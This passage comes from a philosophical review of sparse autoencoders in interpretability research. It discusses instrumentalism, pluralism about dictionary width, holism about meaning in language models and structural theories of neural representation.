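An instrumentalist can set these questions aside. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but are especially good at revealing unknown ones. A dictionary can be useful for this even if it misses many features and splits others. The best width is then the one that yields the most interesting hypotheses, which researchers can test by other means.

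Williams and colleagues give a more philosophical reason not to look for one correct dictionary. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions of a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror its "real" structure. This pluralism need not be instrumentalist, because organisms and cells both exist.

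In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. The main question is whether one dictionary can be more faithful than another regardless of anyone's purpose, and in the case of "short", it seems that one can. A dictionary whose S latent fires on the word matches the ablation result, even if a researcher only wants accurate reconstruction. Instrumentalists also need to explain why many latents recur in a trained network but few do in a random one. However, no comparable result shows that one *width* is more faithful than all others, so this evidence gives little reason to reject pluralism about widths.

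### Holism about meaning

Language models place words with similar meanings close together. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) defends the view that a word's meaning in such a model consists in its proximity to other words, not in its particular coordinates. On this view, two spaces with different numbers of dimensions represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

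SAEs seem to support a rival view, on which a word's meaning is a sum of basic parts. "King" might combine features for *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Grindrod replies that latents make poor basic parts, citing absorption and the combined latents of wide dictionaries. For example, four latents account for most of the activation on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, but one of them already means "grow", so the decomposition hardly explains the word's core meaning. Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, rather than at a more basic level.

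Grindrod doesn't compare dictionaries of different widths, but the view has consequences for them. Similarities between words are relations among the model's own representations, so widening the SAE doesn't change them, and their persistence is not evidence for ESR. Similarities between latents can change, and adding latents can change a latent's nearest neighbours even if no old direction moves. For example, 20 new latents around an old one can replace all ten of its nearest neighbours.

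Grindrod also sees a difficulty in counting features. There is a third direction between any two, so the network of meanings could be infinite. Grindrod answers that meaning is at least partly discrete, since we would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*. Any actual SAE has a finite list of features, but the experimenter chooses its length, so holism needs some other way to decide which directions belong in the network.

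Holism is not a form of ESR, because ESR allows that features have natures we cannot know, while on Grindrod's account there is no meaning beyond the relations. This makes holism closer to ontic structural realism, though it is a view about meaning rather than the physical world.

### Structuralism about neural representations

The closest thing to a direct survey is Culcu's study of five papers on machine learning, which found no structural realism in them. Culcu classified the papers partly by their wording, counting verbs such as "uncover" and "reveal" as signs that researchers treat structure as discovered, and "construct" and "design" as signs that they treat it as imposed. This is evidence about what researchers assume, but not about whether networks have these structures.

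A larger literature covers structural representation, the idea that an internal state represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Philosophers usually contrast such states with detectors, which respond to a specific stimulus and cause an effect. According to Artiga (2026), many philosophers deny that mere detectors represent anything. Most labels for latents describe them as detectors. If these philosophers are right, any representation in the network may lie in the relations among its internal states, which would give structuralism a motivation unrelated to theory change.

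The literature is far from settled, however. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has observed structural representations in the brain at any scale, and Facchin blames much of the disagreement on how people use the term. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, discusses a related dispute about whether a network must resemble its target to represent it.

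*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the idea to language models. For example, the names of similar colours produce similar activations in a model. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find, citing Newman among others. A correspondence could be a coincidence, or a side effect of a correspondence with something else, such as patterns in text. It helps to explain representation only if the system uses it to perform a task. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, which are each active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and in some models of navigation the brain uses this pattern to plan routes.

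Williams discusses correspondences between a model and the world, but the exploitation requirement is also useful for comparing two SAEs. A language model in normal use never runs the SAE, so it can exploit relations among its own activations but not the fact that two latents fire together. The temperature curve in Llama-3.1-8B is a good candidate for a relation the model exploits, because moving the activations along it changed the model's predictions smoothly. SAEs of several designs also recovered matching geometry for such curves, even though their individual latents differed.

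This is the closest existing case to what ESR predicts, but the researchers first found the temperature curve with labelled examples, not by comparing dictionaries. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* recommends going further and trying to find a network's geometry automatically because, it argues, SAEs miss the bigger picture. If that works, the relations worth being a realist about will be those among activations, and researchers may not need to know which of them persist when the dictionary size changes.
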